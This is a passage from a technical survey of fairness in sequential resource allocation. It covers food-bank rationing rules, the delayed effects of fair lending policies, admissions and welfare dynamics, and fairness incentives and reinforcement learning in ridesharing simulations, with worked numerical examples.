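Suppose a truck sets out with 1,000 units for about 1,000 people, and the high estimate is 1,100 people. The lower amount is about 0.91 units per person, and with L = 0.1 the upper amount is about 1.01. Halfway through, ten people are waiting and at most about 560 are still to come. Giving the ten people the upper amount would take 10.1 units, and giving the lower amount to everyone still to come would take at most about 510. Under the rule, the ten people therefore get the upper amount if at least 520 units are left.

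Varying the amount this way can greatly reduce waste. A rule that always gives about L less than the expected fair share can waste about TL units. With T = 10,000 sites and L = T^(−1/3), or about 0.046, that is around 460 units, compared with about 22 for Guarded-Hope.

Sinclair and colleagues also ran simulations based on 2019 averages from a mobile food pantry in New York State. They had no records of individual visits, so they drew the number of people at each site from normal distributions. Guarded-Hope left less stock unused than handing out the constant lower amount did. A higher L reduced the leftovers more but moved people's amounts further from the fair share. Rules that kept recalculating the plan from average future demand left even less, because they handed out everything at the last site.

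### When the second item is uncertain

The two-item example from the start of the report shows how certain a forecast has to be. A has 0, B has 0.5, and the first item is worth 1 to either of them. Now suppose that with probability p the second item is worth 1 to A and 0 to B, and otherwise it is worth 0 to A and 1 to B.

If A gets the first item, the final totals are (2, 0.5) if the second item suits A and (1, 1.5) if it suits B, so the expected minimum is 0.5p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.5p. If B gets the first item, the totals in the same two cases are (1, 1.5) and (0, 2.5), so the expected minimum is p. Helping B first lets the gap grow, and it gives the higher expected minimum only if p is greater than 2/3.

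The threshold depends on the objective. It is ¾ for the expected product of the totals. For the expected logarithm of the product, which SAFFE uses, helping B first is worthwhile only if p is 1, because any chance of leaving A with nothing counts as an infinite loss.

An error in estimating p does harm only if the estimate and the true value are on opposite sides of the 2/3 threshold. If the true p is 0.9 and the decision-maker thinks it is 0.7, helping B first is still right. If the true p is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.7, helping B first gives an expected minimum of 0.5 instead of 0.75. Compared with the greedy choice of helping A, helping B first can raise the expected minimum by at most 0.5, when p is 1, but can lower it by as much as 1, when p is 0. A decision-maker who can't tell whether p is above 2/3 therefore has good reason to help A, who is worse off now.

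### When the demand forecast is wrong

Rationing a stock reverses this asymmetry. In the example with 12 units, the best plan gives A and B 75% of their demand if the probability that C wants 4 units is above ¼, and serves them in full otherwise. Reserving stock for C when C wants nothing lowers the minimum fill rate from 1 to 0.75, while reserving nothing when C wants 4 units lowers it from 0.75 to 0. Underestimating later demand can therefore reduce the minimum fill rate by three times as much as overestimating it.

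Projected proportional allocation responds more gradually than the dynamic programme to errors in the estimated probability of C's demand. Suppose the true probability is ¾, but the decision-maker believes it is 0.2. The dynamic programme serves A and B in full and scores 0.25, while projected proportional allocation keeps a little for C and scores 0.375. If the decision-maker instead believes the probability is one half, the dynamic programme still makes the right choice and scores 0.75, while projected proportional allocation scores 0.54, down from 0.65 with the correct probability.

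Manshadi and colleagues repeated their epidemic simulations with forecasts that were wrong by about 25% on average:

| Rule | Accurate forecast | Demand overestimated | Demand underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected proportional allocation | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.778 |
| Dynamic programme | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.744 |
| Best fixed target | 0.544 | 0.469 | 0.544 |

When the forecast was too low, the dynamic programme sometimes allocated so much stock early that the lowest fill rate was close to zero. A forecast that was too high cut the fixed target from 100% to 49%, and 22% of the stock went to waste. First come, first served needs no forecast, so it would have scored 0.544 in every case. Projected proportional allocation did much better even with the wrong forecasts, partly because it recalculates after each observed demand.

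Hassanzadeh and colleagues varied the estimates of average demand from 50% too low to 50% too high. SAFFE and the two versions of Guarded-Hope used up the stock too early when estimates were too low, leaving less for later arrivals, and held back too much when estimates were too high. SAFFE-D was hardly affected. The researchers attribute this to its discount, which they say can be tuned to the estimation errors. A decision-maker who doesn't know how wrong the estimates are couldn't do that, so SAFFE-D may be less robust in practice.

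If the distribution is unknown but stable, a rule can learn from the arrivals. *Fair Online Resource Allocation* (En, Faenza and colleagues, 2026) studies refugee families who arrive in batches and need places in towns with limited capacity. The algorithm keeps an estimated price for each scarce resource and updates it after every batch. It maximises total welfare minus these prices, while requiring that similar families in the same batch get similar expected outcomes. The expected total falls short of the fair optimum by at most order √T. The fairness condition applies only within a batch, so the algorithm may treat similar families differently if they arrive in different batches.

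A decision-maker can reserve part of the stock even without a forecast or a stable pattern to learn from. Zargari, Nekouyan Jazi and colleagues (2025), in *Online Allocation with Multi-Class Arrivals*, assume only that each arrival belongs to one of a known number of groups and that valuations within each group lie in a known range. Their algorithm sets aside part of the stock for each group and makes the rest available to everyone, requiring higher valuations as the stock runs down. A larger reserve protects groups that come late or have low valuations but leaves less for the arrivals who would benefit most.

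## Models in which an allocation changes the people who receive it

The models so far add each allocation to a recipient's total and leave the recipient otherwise unchanged. But some allocations also change the recipient's later opportunities. A borrower who repays a loan can borrow more easily next time, while one who defaults may not be able to borrow at all. Correcting an inequality in the current round can therefore hurt the people the correction was meant to help.

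### How a loan can hurt the borrower

The standard example comes from Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. A bank sees each applicant's credit score and knows the probability p that someone with that score will repay. A borrower's score rises by C⁺ after repayment and changes by C⁻, a negative number, after a default. The expected change is

p × C⁺ + (1 − p) × C⁻.

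In their simulations, Liu and colleagues set C⁺ to 75 and C⁻ to −150, which makes the expected change 225p − 150. It is zero when p is 2/3. A borrower with p = 0.7 gains 7.5 points on average, and one with p = 0.5 loses 37.5. The constants were chosen to illustrate the model and were not estimated. The model also leaves out any good the borrower did with the money.

The bank has its own break-even point, which is p = 0.8 if a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns. On average, a loan to a borrower with p between 2/3 and 0.8 raises the borrower's score but loses the bank money. A bank that only maximises profit lends to nobody below 0.8, so it never lowers a group's average score. The same is true whenever the bank's break-even point is at least as high as the borrowers'. Liu and colleagues consider this condition realistic because a bank can lose the whole amount lent but earns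 only the interest.

### When equal approval rates harm and when they help

A common standard of per-round fairness requires the bank to approve the same share of applicants in each group. Suppose a disadvantaged group has 100 applicants, of whom 20 repay with probability 0.9, 20 with probability 0.7 and 60 with probability 0.5. The bank approves the safest applicants first.

| Approval rate in the disadvantaged group | Average change in the group's score |
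|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +10.5 |
| 40% | +12 |
| 60% | +4.5 |
| 72% | 0 |
| 80% | −3 |

Raising the group's approval rate helps the group until the rate reaches 40%. Beyond that, each extra loan goes to someone it will probably leave worse off. Above 44%, the group does worse than it would if the bank maximised profit, and above 72% its average score falls.

If approval rates must be equal, the bank picks the most profitable common rate, which depends on the relative sizes of the groups. Suppose that 80% of the advantaged group repay with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.5. Without the equal-rate requirement, the bank would approve 80% of them. If a repaid loan earns 1, the average loan earns 0.5 when the probability of repayment is 0.9, loses 0.5 when it is 0.7 and loses 1.5 when it is 0.5. Raising the common rate from 20% to 40% therefore increases profit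 if the disadvantaged group makes up less than half of all applicants, and raising it further to 80% increases profit if that group makes up less than a quarter.

So equal rates help the disadvantaged group if it makes up between a quarter and a half of applicants, raising its average gain from 10.5 to 12 points. If the group is smaller, equal rates harm it, and its average score falls by 3 points. If it is larger, the bank cuts the advantaged group's rate to 20% and the disadvantaged group gains nothing. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that a small enough group can receive too many loans, because the bank loses little by overlending to it.

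They prove similar results for *equal opportunity*, which requires equal approval rates among those who would repay. Neither standard is safer in every case. Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to a disadvantaged group if the group consists mainly of very strong and very weak applicants, because a profit-maximising bank then already approves nearly everyone in it who would repay.

Liu and colleagues also applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing white and Black borrowers. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, but equal opportunity and profit maximisation did not. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the three policies lowered it. At that ratio the bank breaks even only if the probability of repayment is 10/11, so profit maximisation rejects many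 people whom a loan would help. This leaves more room to increase lending without lowering the average score.

Errors in the scores can also strengthen the case for a correction. If the bank underestimates how likely a group is to repay, it lends too little to that group, and pressure to lend more is less likely to result in too much lending. With a good model of how loans affect borrowers, the bank could also target their outcomes directly. Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting lost profit. In the example, this means a 40% approval rate, which would eliminate the bank's profit on the group.

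These results, including the finding that profit maximisation does no harm, cover a single round. In *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), simulated decision-makers who maximised profit did as much long-run harm as those who enforced equal opportunity at each decision. Only those who aimed for equal outcomes closed the wealth gap.

### What happens to people who are turned down

Liu and colleagues assume that a rejected applicant's score stays the same. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, drop this assumption and let a rejection lower the score too. In most of their experiments it costs 50 points. A loan is then better for the applicant than a rejection if

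225p − 150 > −50,

that is, if p is above 4/9 instead of 2/3. An applicant with p = 0.5 loses 37.5 points on average with a loan and 50 without one. In medicine, the comparison can be even more one-sided. If an ineffective treatment does no harm and an untreated illness gets worse, treating is always better for the patient than not treating.

Lending to people slightly below the break-even point can also benefit the lender. Suppose that a default costs five times the profit on a repaid loan, so the lender breaks even at a repayment probability of p = 5/6, and that repaying raises a borrower's p to 0.9. The first loan to someone at the break-even point earns nothing on average. But with probability 5/6 the borrower repays, and a second loan then earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 times the profit on a repaid loan. If the borrower defaults, the lender turns down the next application and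 loses nothing more. Approving the first loan is therefore worth 5/6 × 0.4 = 1/3 of the profit on a repaid loan. This gain can cover a small expected loss on the first loan, so the lender can approve some applicants below the break-even point.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested this with credit scores for white and Black Americans. Each policy minimised a weighted sum of the lender's loss and the rejection rate of the worse-off group. They then let the decisions change people's scores and applied the same policy again. When repayment raised a score by 75, for any weight on fairness below about 0.19, some higher weight would have been better for the lender or the worse-off group and no worse for the other. At a weight of 0.19, the minimum score required of Black applicants was about 580, compared with 655 under pure profit maximisation, and the minimum for white applicants was unchanged. The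 cutoff of 0.19 rose to 0.27 when repayment raised scores by 150 and fell to 0.09 when it raised them by 37.5.

Measuring unfairness by the gap between the two rejection rates changed the result. A lender can narrow that gap by rejecting more white applicants, who made up 88% of the sample. The losses on this group outweighed the gains from lending to more Black applicants, and the lender did best by putting no weight on fairness.

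A lender's results can improve while its borrowers become worse off. In another experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that repayment never raised a score and that a default lowered it by 150. They measured the lender's loss by the number of wrong decisions, including rejections of people who would have repaid. As the lender approved more Black applicants, many defaulted, and the lender became more accurate because their scores fell so far that rejecting them next time was usually correct.

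Rejected applicants also differ in how close they are to approval. *Equal Improvability* (2022) gives an example in which a bank approves the same share of two groups, but the rejected members of one group are much further from the cut-off. Those applicants may give up trying to improve, which could widen the gap between the groups. The paper instead proposes that the same share of each group's rejected applicants should be able to qualify with a given amount of effort.

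### Feedback within groups and across generations

A decision can also affect people who didn't apply, for example by changing their incentives or giving them role models. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-Term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) studies how decisions change the share of a group that is qualified. A simple version shows why the effect can go either way. Suppose that between rounds an unqualified person becomes qualified with probability a, and a qualified person stays qualified with probability b. The share who are qualified settles at

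a/(1 − b + a).

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, the share is 50%. Approving more unqualified people might give them resources and experience that raise a to 0.3, and the share would then rise to 60%. It might instead weaken their reason to make an effort and lower a to 0.1, and the share would then fall to 33%. Zhang and colleagues find that per-round fairness can reduce or increase inequality between groups, depending on what drives these transitions and on how group membership affects the information the decision-maker sees.

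*From Fair Decision Making to Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2019) studies when equal selection rates, as a form of affirmative action, make groups equally qualified in the long run. In some cases, unconstrained selection already leads to equal qualification, and requiring equal rates can undo it. In others, only the constraint produces equality, but the groups may settle at a lower level of qualification. The paper also identifies cases in which the constraint makes the groups equal and improves all of them.

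*Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility* (Heidari and Kleinberg, 2021) looks at effects on the recipients' children. Graduates tend to earn more, so their children are more likely to grow up with advantages. Suppose that an applicant from a rich family would graduate with probability 0.8 and one from a poor family with probability 0.75. If the poorer applicant graduates, their child's chance of success rises by 0.2, while the richer applicant's child is well off either way. A society that values the next generation's success at a fraction γ of its own should choose the poorer applicant if 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.2 × γ is greater than 0.8, which is true when γ is above 1/3. Heidari and Kleinberg show that a society that cares only about total success can favour poorer applicants in this way, temporarily or permanently.

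Segal, George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias Dynamics in Sequential Allocations*, study a college that wants as many of its students as possible to succeed. Two groups have the same range of ability, but bias in society multiplies the disadvantaged group's chances of success by a factor s between 0 and 1. In the main experiments, the disadvantaged group makes up 30% of applicants, the college admits 15% of all applicants, and s can't fall below 0.7. In one version of the model, s rises with the disadvantaged group's representation, from 0.7 if the college admits nobody from that group to 1 if it admits the same share of both groups.

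We can use their figures to work out what a myopic college would do. Suppose there are 10,000 applicants a year and s starts at 0.7. If the college chooses the 1,500 applicants most likely to succeed, it takes all of them from the advantaged group, and about 1,339 succeed. Because it admits nobody from the disadvantaged group, s stays at 0.7, and the college makes the same choice every year.

If the college instead admits 15% of each group, only about 1,263 students succeed in the first year. The bias then disappears, and about 1,388 succeed every year from the second on. The college has 76 fewer successes in the first year but almost 50 more in each later year, so it is ahead by the end of the third year.

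Segal and colleagues find the same pattern when they compute the college's best policy for different discount factors, which set how much weight the college gives to later years. In the first year, a college that gives the future more weight has fewer successful students but a fairer result. Over 150 years, it has more successful students and a fairer result. But the differences in the number of successful students are small. Even removing the bias completely raises the number by less than 4% in the example.

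In a second version of the model, s depends on how well the admitted students from the disadvantaged group do compared with the others. Admitting weaker applicants from the group can then reinforce a stereotype. If s starts at 0.7, equal admission rates raise it to 0.91, while admitting only the very best applicants from the disadvantaged group raises it to about 0.93. Under these conditions, a college that wants to reduce bias should set a higher admission standard for the disadvantaged group. Oddly, the formula also raises s if the college admits nobody from the group, even though no student's success could then change anyone's mind.

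### The price of fairness in a single round

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, ask how much a lender loses by keeping two groups' average scores close together. They build on the lending model and sort applicants into four categories by whether a loan is expected to earn the lender money and whether it is expected to raise the applicant's score. The last column uses the break-even points from the earlier example, 0.8 for the lender and 2/3 for the borrower.

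| Category | Lender | Applicant's score | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable and improving | Gains | Rises | 0.8 or more |
| Extractive candidates | Gains | Falls | None |
| Investment candidates | Loses | Rises | From 2/3 to 0.8 |
| Unprofitable and degrading | Loses | Falls | Below 2/3 |

The extractive category is empty because the lender's break-even point is higher than the borrower's. If the lender lost only as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, it would break even at 0.5 and could profit from borrowers between 0.5 and 2/3 while lowering their scores.

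Jabbari and Wang call a decision fair if the groups' average scores afterwards differ by at most α. They prove that in a single round the price of fairness can approach 1 as α approaches zero. Suppose everyone in group A is certain to repay and gains one point from repaying, while a loan to anyone in group B loses the lender money and leaves the borrower's score unchanged on average. Group A's average score starts 0.01 points higher, and α is 0.05. Loans to B can't reduce the gap and each loan to A widens it, so the lender can approve only 4% of A. It loses 96% of its profit, and group B gains nothing.

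The price can also approach 1 when the groups are almost identical. Suppose that 99% of each group are people the lender should never lend to, because a loan would lose money and lower their scores. The groups differ only in the remaining 1%, who are like A's members in one group and like B's in the other. The same argument applies, but lending to all the good applicants in A now widens the gap between the averages by only 0.01 points. The price is high only if α is much smaller than that. If the groups start almost level and α is 0.001, the lender can approve only a tenth of these applicants and loses about 90% of its profit. The theorem therefore concerns a requirement of nearly exact equality, and a small tolerance would remove the loss of profit in this example.

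### Investing over many rounds

The price can fall over many rounds. Investment candidates lose the lender money at first, but their scores rise on average, and many eventually become profitable. Suppose a borrower costs the lender 0.5 per round for ten rounds and then earns it 1 per round. After 20 rounds, the lender has made 5, compared with the 20 it could have made from someone who was profitable from the start. After 1,000 rounds, it has made 985 out of a possible 1,000. The early loss is fixed, so it becomes a smaller share of the possible profit as the number of rounds grows.

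Jabbari and Wang analyse two investment policies of this kind. Under the first, the lender keeps lending to profitable applicants and investment candidates who have repaid every time so far. In the long run, the price of fairness falls to the order of the borrowers' initial risk of default. Under the second, the lender makes each person many loans before updating their score, which evens out good and bad luck, and the price falls to zero. Neither policy aims at equality between the groups. If the gap closes, it is because members of both groups eventually reach the maximum score.

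The proofs need strong assumptions. For the first policy, the chance of default among all borrowers must be very small compared with the gap between the groups. If that chance must be 1% or less, for example, investment candidates can exist only if a default costs the lender at least 99 times what a repaid loan earns, since otherwise lending to them would be profitable. Each repayment must also cut the borrower's risk of default by at least two thirds. For the second policy, a loan must be expected to raise every applicant's score, which rules out the category whose scores would fall. The number of loans before each update must be at least 5(C⁺ − C⁻) log T. With Liu's constants and 100 rounds, that is about 5,200 loans per person.

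The argument for the first policy also depends on the groups having similar shares of people who never get loans, an assumption Jabbari and Wang don't list. Suppose that 90% of group A and 60% of group B have scores of 80, and everyone else has a score of 10 and is too risky to lend to. The averages are 73 and 52. If everyone at 80 rises to the maximum of 100, the averages become 91 and 64. The gap grows from 21 to 27 because loans raise only the scores of people who receive them, and a larger share of group A does.

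Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds, with 70% in the higher-scoring group. They compared their investment policy with three others: one that maximised immediate profit, one that also kept the expected gap below a small limit, and one that forced the expected gap to zero in every round. The investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than the other three, even though the simulated repayment probabilities rose steadily with the score and didn't satisfy the assumption about rapidly falling risk.

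However, the comparison may have been too easy. In the settings given in the paper's appendix, a repayment earns the lender 2 and raises the borrower's score by 2, while a default costs the lender 2 and lowers the score by 14. The lender therefore breaks even when the probability of repayment is 0.5, but the borrower breaks even only at 0.875. A typical member of the lower-scoring group repays with probability 0.7, so each loan earns the lender 0.8 on average and lowers the borrower's score by 2.8. A lender that maximises immediate profit would keep lending to these people and damage the credit of its own future customers. The paper says that all its settings rule out such extractive lending, so the printed numbers may contain a mistake.

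In simulations reported in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), a policy designed for long-run fairness achieved very low unfairness and positive total utility, but a short-term policy that ignored fairness achieved higher total utility. Short-term policies that enforced fairness ended with negative total utility.

### Helping the neediest when welfare decays

The lending models support caution about helping the worst-off people, because a loan is most likely to harm those with the lowest scores. *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025) reaches a different conclusion for people whose welfare tends to decline without intervention. It compares a need-first policy, which always helps the worst-off person, with a utilitarian one, which always makes the intervention with the largest immediate gain. Wu and colleagues prove that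 need-first can produce higher total welfare in the long run even when the utilitarian policy does better at first, and they derive the conditions under which this happens.

A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose that a person whose welfare is 20 or more stays the same without help and gains 4 from help. A person below 20 loses 1 per round without help and gains only 2 from it. Person A starts at 30 and person B at 19, and there is enough money to help one of them per round.

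Helping A raises the total by 3, because A gains 4 and B loses 1. Helping B raises it by 2, so the utilitarian policy helps A in every round. The need-first policy helps B, who reaches 21 and no longer declines. From then on, whoever gets the help gains 4 and nobody loses anything.

| After round | Utilitarian: A, B | Total | Need-first: A, B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34, 18 | 52 | 30, 21 | 51 |
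| 2 | 38, 17 | 55 | 30, 25 | 55 |
| 3 | 42, 16 | 58 | 30, 29 | 59 |
| 10 | 70, 9 | 79 | 42, 45 | 87 |

Need-first is behind after one round, level after two and ahead from the third on. Someone who evaluated the policies after the first round would choose the wrong one. If B started at 10 instead of 19, B would need five rounds of help to reach 20, and need-first would catch up only after ten rounds.

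The need-first policy can also fail completely if there isn't enough help. Suppose there are three people like B, all starting at 10, and still only one intervention per round. Need-first helps them in turn. In every three rounds, each person gains 2 once and loses 1 twice, so none makes lasting progress toward 20. The utilitarian policy helps A instead and raises the total by 1 per round. Helping one of the three until that person reaches 20, then moving to the next, could eventually do better than either policy, but people in greater need would have to wait.

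### What decides whether a correction pays off

A rough calculation applies to many of these models. Let L be what a correction costs in the current round, compared with the choice that looks best at the time. Let G be the gain in each later round from the change in the recipients' condition. After H more rounds, the correction has paid for itself if

H × G > L.

G is the difference between what happens to recipients with help and what would have happened to them without it. In the college example, L is 76 successful students and G is almost 50 per year, so two more years are enough for the total gain to exceed L. In the example with decaying welfare, L and G are both 1, and need-first is ahead once H reaches 2.

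If G is negative, waiting longer doesn't help. A loan to someone with p = 0.5 lowers their score by 37.5 points on average. The lower score reduces their chance of repaying the next loan, so more loans make the harm worse. But if rejection lowers their score by 50 points, they are better off with the loan. Whether the loan is a good idea depends as much on the effect of rejection as on the effect of the loan. It also depends on whether the decision-maker can offer something else. Segal and colleagues mention private tutoring, which could raise the success of admitted students without changing the admission standards.

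The hardest case is when the decision-maker doesn't know whether G is positive. In Segal and colleagues' model, a lower bar for the disadvantaged group makes bias decline faster if bias depends on representation and more slowly if it depends on relative success. They simulated colleges that didn't know which was true and learned from 500 rounds of admissions. Some colleges averaged over several plausible models of how bias changes, some planned for the worst of these models, and some picked one model at random and acted on it.

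Averaging was usually the best of the three methods, but the policy that lost the fewest successful students was not always the fairest. When representation caused the bias, the two worst-case policies had the best and worst fairness results of all the policies, although they differed only in whether the college considered three models or five.

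## Simulation experiments with greedy, learned and planned policies

Whether correcting unfairness now is worthwhile depends on how the current decision affects later rounds, which nobody can work out by hand in a busy system. For example, a taxi that takes a passenger across Manhattan can't reach the customers it could have reached before, so other taxis have to serve them. Researchers therefore build a simulator, run several policies in it and compare the results.

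### A fairness bonus for each match

Modern dispatching programs collect ride requests for about a minute and then match them to vehicles all at once. They score each possible match by adding the value of the ride to the estimated value of what the vehicle can do afterwards, and choose the combination of matches with the highest total score.

Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh (2023), in *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems*, add a fairness bonus to this score. They group passengers by the neighbourhoods they travel between. If z is the share of a group's past requests that the service has met and z̄ is the average share over all groups, the bonus for a request is

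β × (z̄ − z),

where β is the weight on fairness. For drivers, the bonus is proportional to the gap between the average income and the driver's own, multiplied by the value of the ride.

Suppose the average group gets 80% of its rides. A driver can pick up someone from a group that gets 60% or someone from a group that gets 90%. Without a bonus, their scores are 1 and 1.5. With β = 2, the first passenger gets a bonus of 0.4 and the second a penalty of 0.2, so the scores become 1.4 and 1.3 and the first passenger gets the ride. Kumar and colleagues also test a version without penalties. The scores are then 1.4 and 1.5, so the second passenger gets the ride. β would have to be above 2.5 for the first passenger to get it.

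The bonus is a greedy rule with memory, even though the rest of the score may look ahead to future rides.

Kumar and colleagues simulated 24 hours of taxi requests in Manhattan with 1,000 vehicles. They compared the bonus with FairNN, a policy that Raman, Shah and Dickerson published in 2021. FairNN learns to estimate the later value of a match, including a fairness penalty for variance in service rates or drivers' incomes. Kumar and colleagues measured fairness by the result for the worst-off group or driver and by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same.

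For passengers, the learned policy, FairNN, was fairer than the bonus with penalties at one end of the range, where the service met only about 65% of requests. But the bonus without penalties was about as fair as FairNN and served many more passengers. For drivers, both versions of the bonus did better than FairNN.

This is weak evidence against looking ahead, because FairNN had other disadvantages. Once a group has made 1,000 requests, one more ride changes its service rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so a single decision barely changes the variance and gives FairNN little to learn from. The bonus depends on the size of the gap, so it doesn't fade as requests accumulate. FairNN also needs complete retraining for every new fairness weight. Kumar and colleagues call their bonus myopic. They accept that planning could do better where a worse choice now leads to fairer results later, but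 expect such cases to be infrequent in practice.

### How a learned policy estimates later effects

Reinforcement learning estimates later effects by trial and error. The program keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-run reward from each action in each situation. After every action, it moves the estimate towards

reward received + γ × (value of the best next action),

where γ is between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of later rewards.

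*DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) applies this to fairness by making the reward depend on the change in the fairness of everyone's totals. Over a whole run, these changes add up to the final fairness minus the starting fairness, so with γ = 1 the program optimizes for final fairness. With γ = 0, it becomes a greedy rule with memory.

In the two-item example, A starts with 0 and B with 0.5, and only A can use the second item. If A gets the first item, the minimum rises by 0.5 immediately and does not rise again. If B gets it, the minimum stays at 0 until the next round, when it rises by 1. The program initially sees no benefit from choosing B, but if it tries B at random a few times, it learns that the next round brings a reward of 1, and its estimate for choosing B rises towards γ. It then prefers B if γ is above 0.5.

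In one *DECAF* test, four participants share a job over 100 steps. Whoever holds the job gets a reward of 1 per step, and nobody else can take it until the holder has left it empty for a step. A greedy rule for Nash welfare never hands the job over, because an empty step helps nobody. Handing it over as often as possible is fair but leaves the job empty for half the steps. The best equal schedule needs only three handovers and gives each participant a total reward of 24.

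| Policy | Total utility | Worst-off participant |
|---|---|---|
| One participant keeps the job | 100 | 0 |
| Constant handovers | 50 | 12.5 |
| Best equal schedule | 96 | 24 |
| DECAF, one estimate for utility and fairness | 96.3 | 21.8 |
| DECAF, separate estimates | 95.8 | 22.2 |
| DECAF, fairness estimate added to an existing utility estimate | 96.0 | 22.7 |
| SOTO, fairer of two versions | 90.9 | 10.6 |
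| FEN | 99.9 | 0 |

SOTO and FEN, which were trained for five times as many steps as DECAF, are earlier learning methods designed for participants who act independently. DECAF has a central program that combines the participants' estimates and makes the allocation. The comparison shows that DECAF learned to sacrifice a few steps for a fairer result, but it doesn't show how much of DECAF's lead comes from foresight rather than central control.

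DECAF had no such advantage in a test where one item per step went to one of five participants. The worst-off participant got 12% to 16% of the items under DECAF's three versions and 15% under the other methods. Taking turns would have given each participant 20%. Kumar and Yeoh didn't test DECAF on ride-matching or compare it with the fairness bonus.

### A bonus based on long-run estimates

*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) proposes GIFF, a method that combines the two approaches. GIFF starts with estimates of long-run value learned without regard to fairness. To calculate a driver's bonus for a match, it adds the match's estimated long-run value to the driver's total, leaves everyone else's total unchanged, and measures the change in fairness.

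GIFF evaluates each person's gain separately, so it can misjudge a combination of matches. If two drivers have equal totals and each gains one unit, the variance stays at zero, but either gain alone would raise it to 0.25. GIFF adds these changes and counts the pair of matches as a loss of 0.5. Kumar and Yeoh prove that if the long-run estimates are accurate, GIFF can underestimate the improvement in fairness but never overestimate it. The proof covers variance, α-fairness, max-min fairness and a Gini-based measure.

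Kumar and Yeoh compared GIFF with the earlier bonus on four hours of morning taxi requests, again with 1,000 vehicles in Manhattan. For drivers, GIFF better balanced fairness against the share of requests served. At high weights, the earlier bonus without penalties left drivers' numbers of trips more unequal than no correction did. For passengers, GIFF beat the bonus with penalties but at best matched the one without them, and only after they removed the penalties from GIFF too.

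Some of GIFF's advantage may not come from foresight. Kumar and Yeoh also tested it on homelessness services data, where each household gets one of four kinds of help and there are no later rounds to plan for. GIFF again did better overall than an adapted version of the earlier bonus, across 38 ways of dividing households into groups.

GIFF needs a further adjustment for the job-sharing test. Nash welfare rises whenever the holder gains, so GIFF's basic bonus never favours leaving the job. Kumar and Yeoh add a correction that lowers the holder's score if others would benefit more. For example, if the holder has 20 units and someone else has 4, one more unit adds 0.05 to the logarithm of the holder's total and 0.22 to that of the other person. With this correction, GIFF came close to the best equal schedule without any training for fairness. But Kumar and Yeoh found the right settings by trying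 many combinations and comparing the resulting fairness and utility, which partly made up for the formula not looking ahead.

### Why history makes learning difficult

Including past totals in the state, as Alamdari and colleagues do, greatly increases the number of situations a learning program may face. Suppose ten recipients each gain up to 1 per round, and the program rounds totals to whole units. After 100 rounds, each total can take about 100 values, so there are about 10²⁰ combinations. After 10,000 rounds, there are about 10⁴⁰.

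Alamdari and colleagues generate extra training examples so that the program needs less experience to learn. Once the program has tried an allocation with one set of past totals, it can calculate what the same allocation would have done with another. This doesn't limit the number of possible combinations of totals. Replacing totals with averages keeps the numbers small, but the program must also track how many rounds have passed, and each new round changes the averages less.

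In their work on past-discounting, Kumar and Yeoh limit the number of combinations by letting old rounds fade. The remembered total Z follows

Z(t) = d × Z(t−1) + u(t),

where u(t) is the utility from the current round and d is the discount factor. The weights of all rounds, 1, d, d² and so on, add up to less than 1/(1 − d), so the remembered total never exceeds 1/(1 − d) times the most that anyone can gain in one round. With d = 0.99 and a maximum gain of 1, the limit is 100, so the number of combinations in the example stays at about 10²⁰. An old round loses half its weight after about 7 rounds when d is 0.9 and after about 69 when d is 0.99.

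Kumar and Yeoh tested this in a simulation with ten recipients and two items per round. Each recipient's value for an item was a random number, between 0.8 and 1 for two advantaged recipients and between 0 and 1 for the other eight. The program chose which two recipients got the items. Its reward gave 90% weight to the change in fairness, measured on the remembered totals, and 10% to utility. They trained it for a million rounds in each setting, with runs of 100 to 10,000 rounds, and repeated each setting ten times. They assessed the results on the true totals, without discounting.

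The memoryless version kept choosing the two advantaged recipients. With perfect recall, the program learned to be fair in runs of up to 500 rounds, but it did worse in longer runs, and at 10,000 rounds it was no fairer than the memoryless version. With a suitable discount, it learned to be fair at every run length. A value of 0.9 was enough for Nash welfare, but max-min fairness needed 0.99. Kumar and Yeoh attribute the difference to the minimum changing less often, which gives the program less feedback.

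However, the failure with perfect recall depends on the amount of training. A million rounds of training contain 10,000 complete runs if each run lasts 100 rounds, but only 100 if each lasts 10,000. Kumar and Yeoh acknowledge that perfect recall might succeed with more training, although longer runs would need more of it.

The experiment is also better evidence about learning than about memory. Discounting helps a program that has to learn how to use its memory, but a simple formula such as the proportional fair rule can use the full record without training. That rule works well when values come from fixed distributions and earlier decisions don't affect them, as in this simulator, but Kumar and Yeoh didn't include it in the comparison.

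### Does discounting forgive old wrongs?

An obvious objection to discounting is that past unfairness eventually stops affecting the score even if nobody corrects it. If the two lecturers in the example by Torres and colleagues split all future courses equally, the gap of five courses never closes, but a discounted fairness score rises towards its maximum of 1. It reaches 0.99 after 26 semesters if d is 0.9, and after five if d is 0.5.

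Kumar and Yeoh defend discounting partly with psychology research, which finds that people give less weight to distant events and are more willing to forgive old wrongs. This makes discounting a reasonable model of how people judge fairness, but it doesn't show that they are right to judge it that way. Discounting also erases an old imbalance whether or not the lecturer who was treated unfairly has chosen to overlook it.

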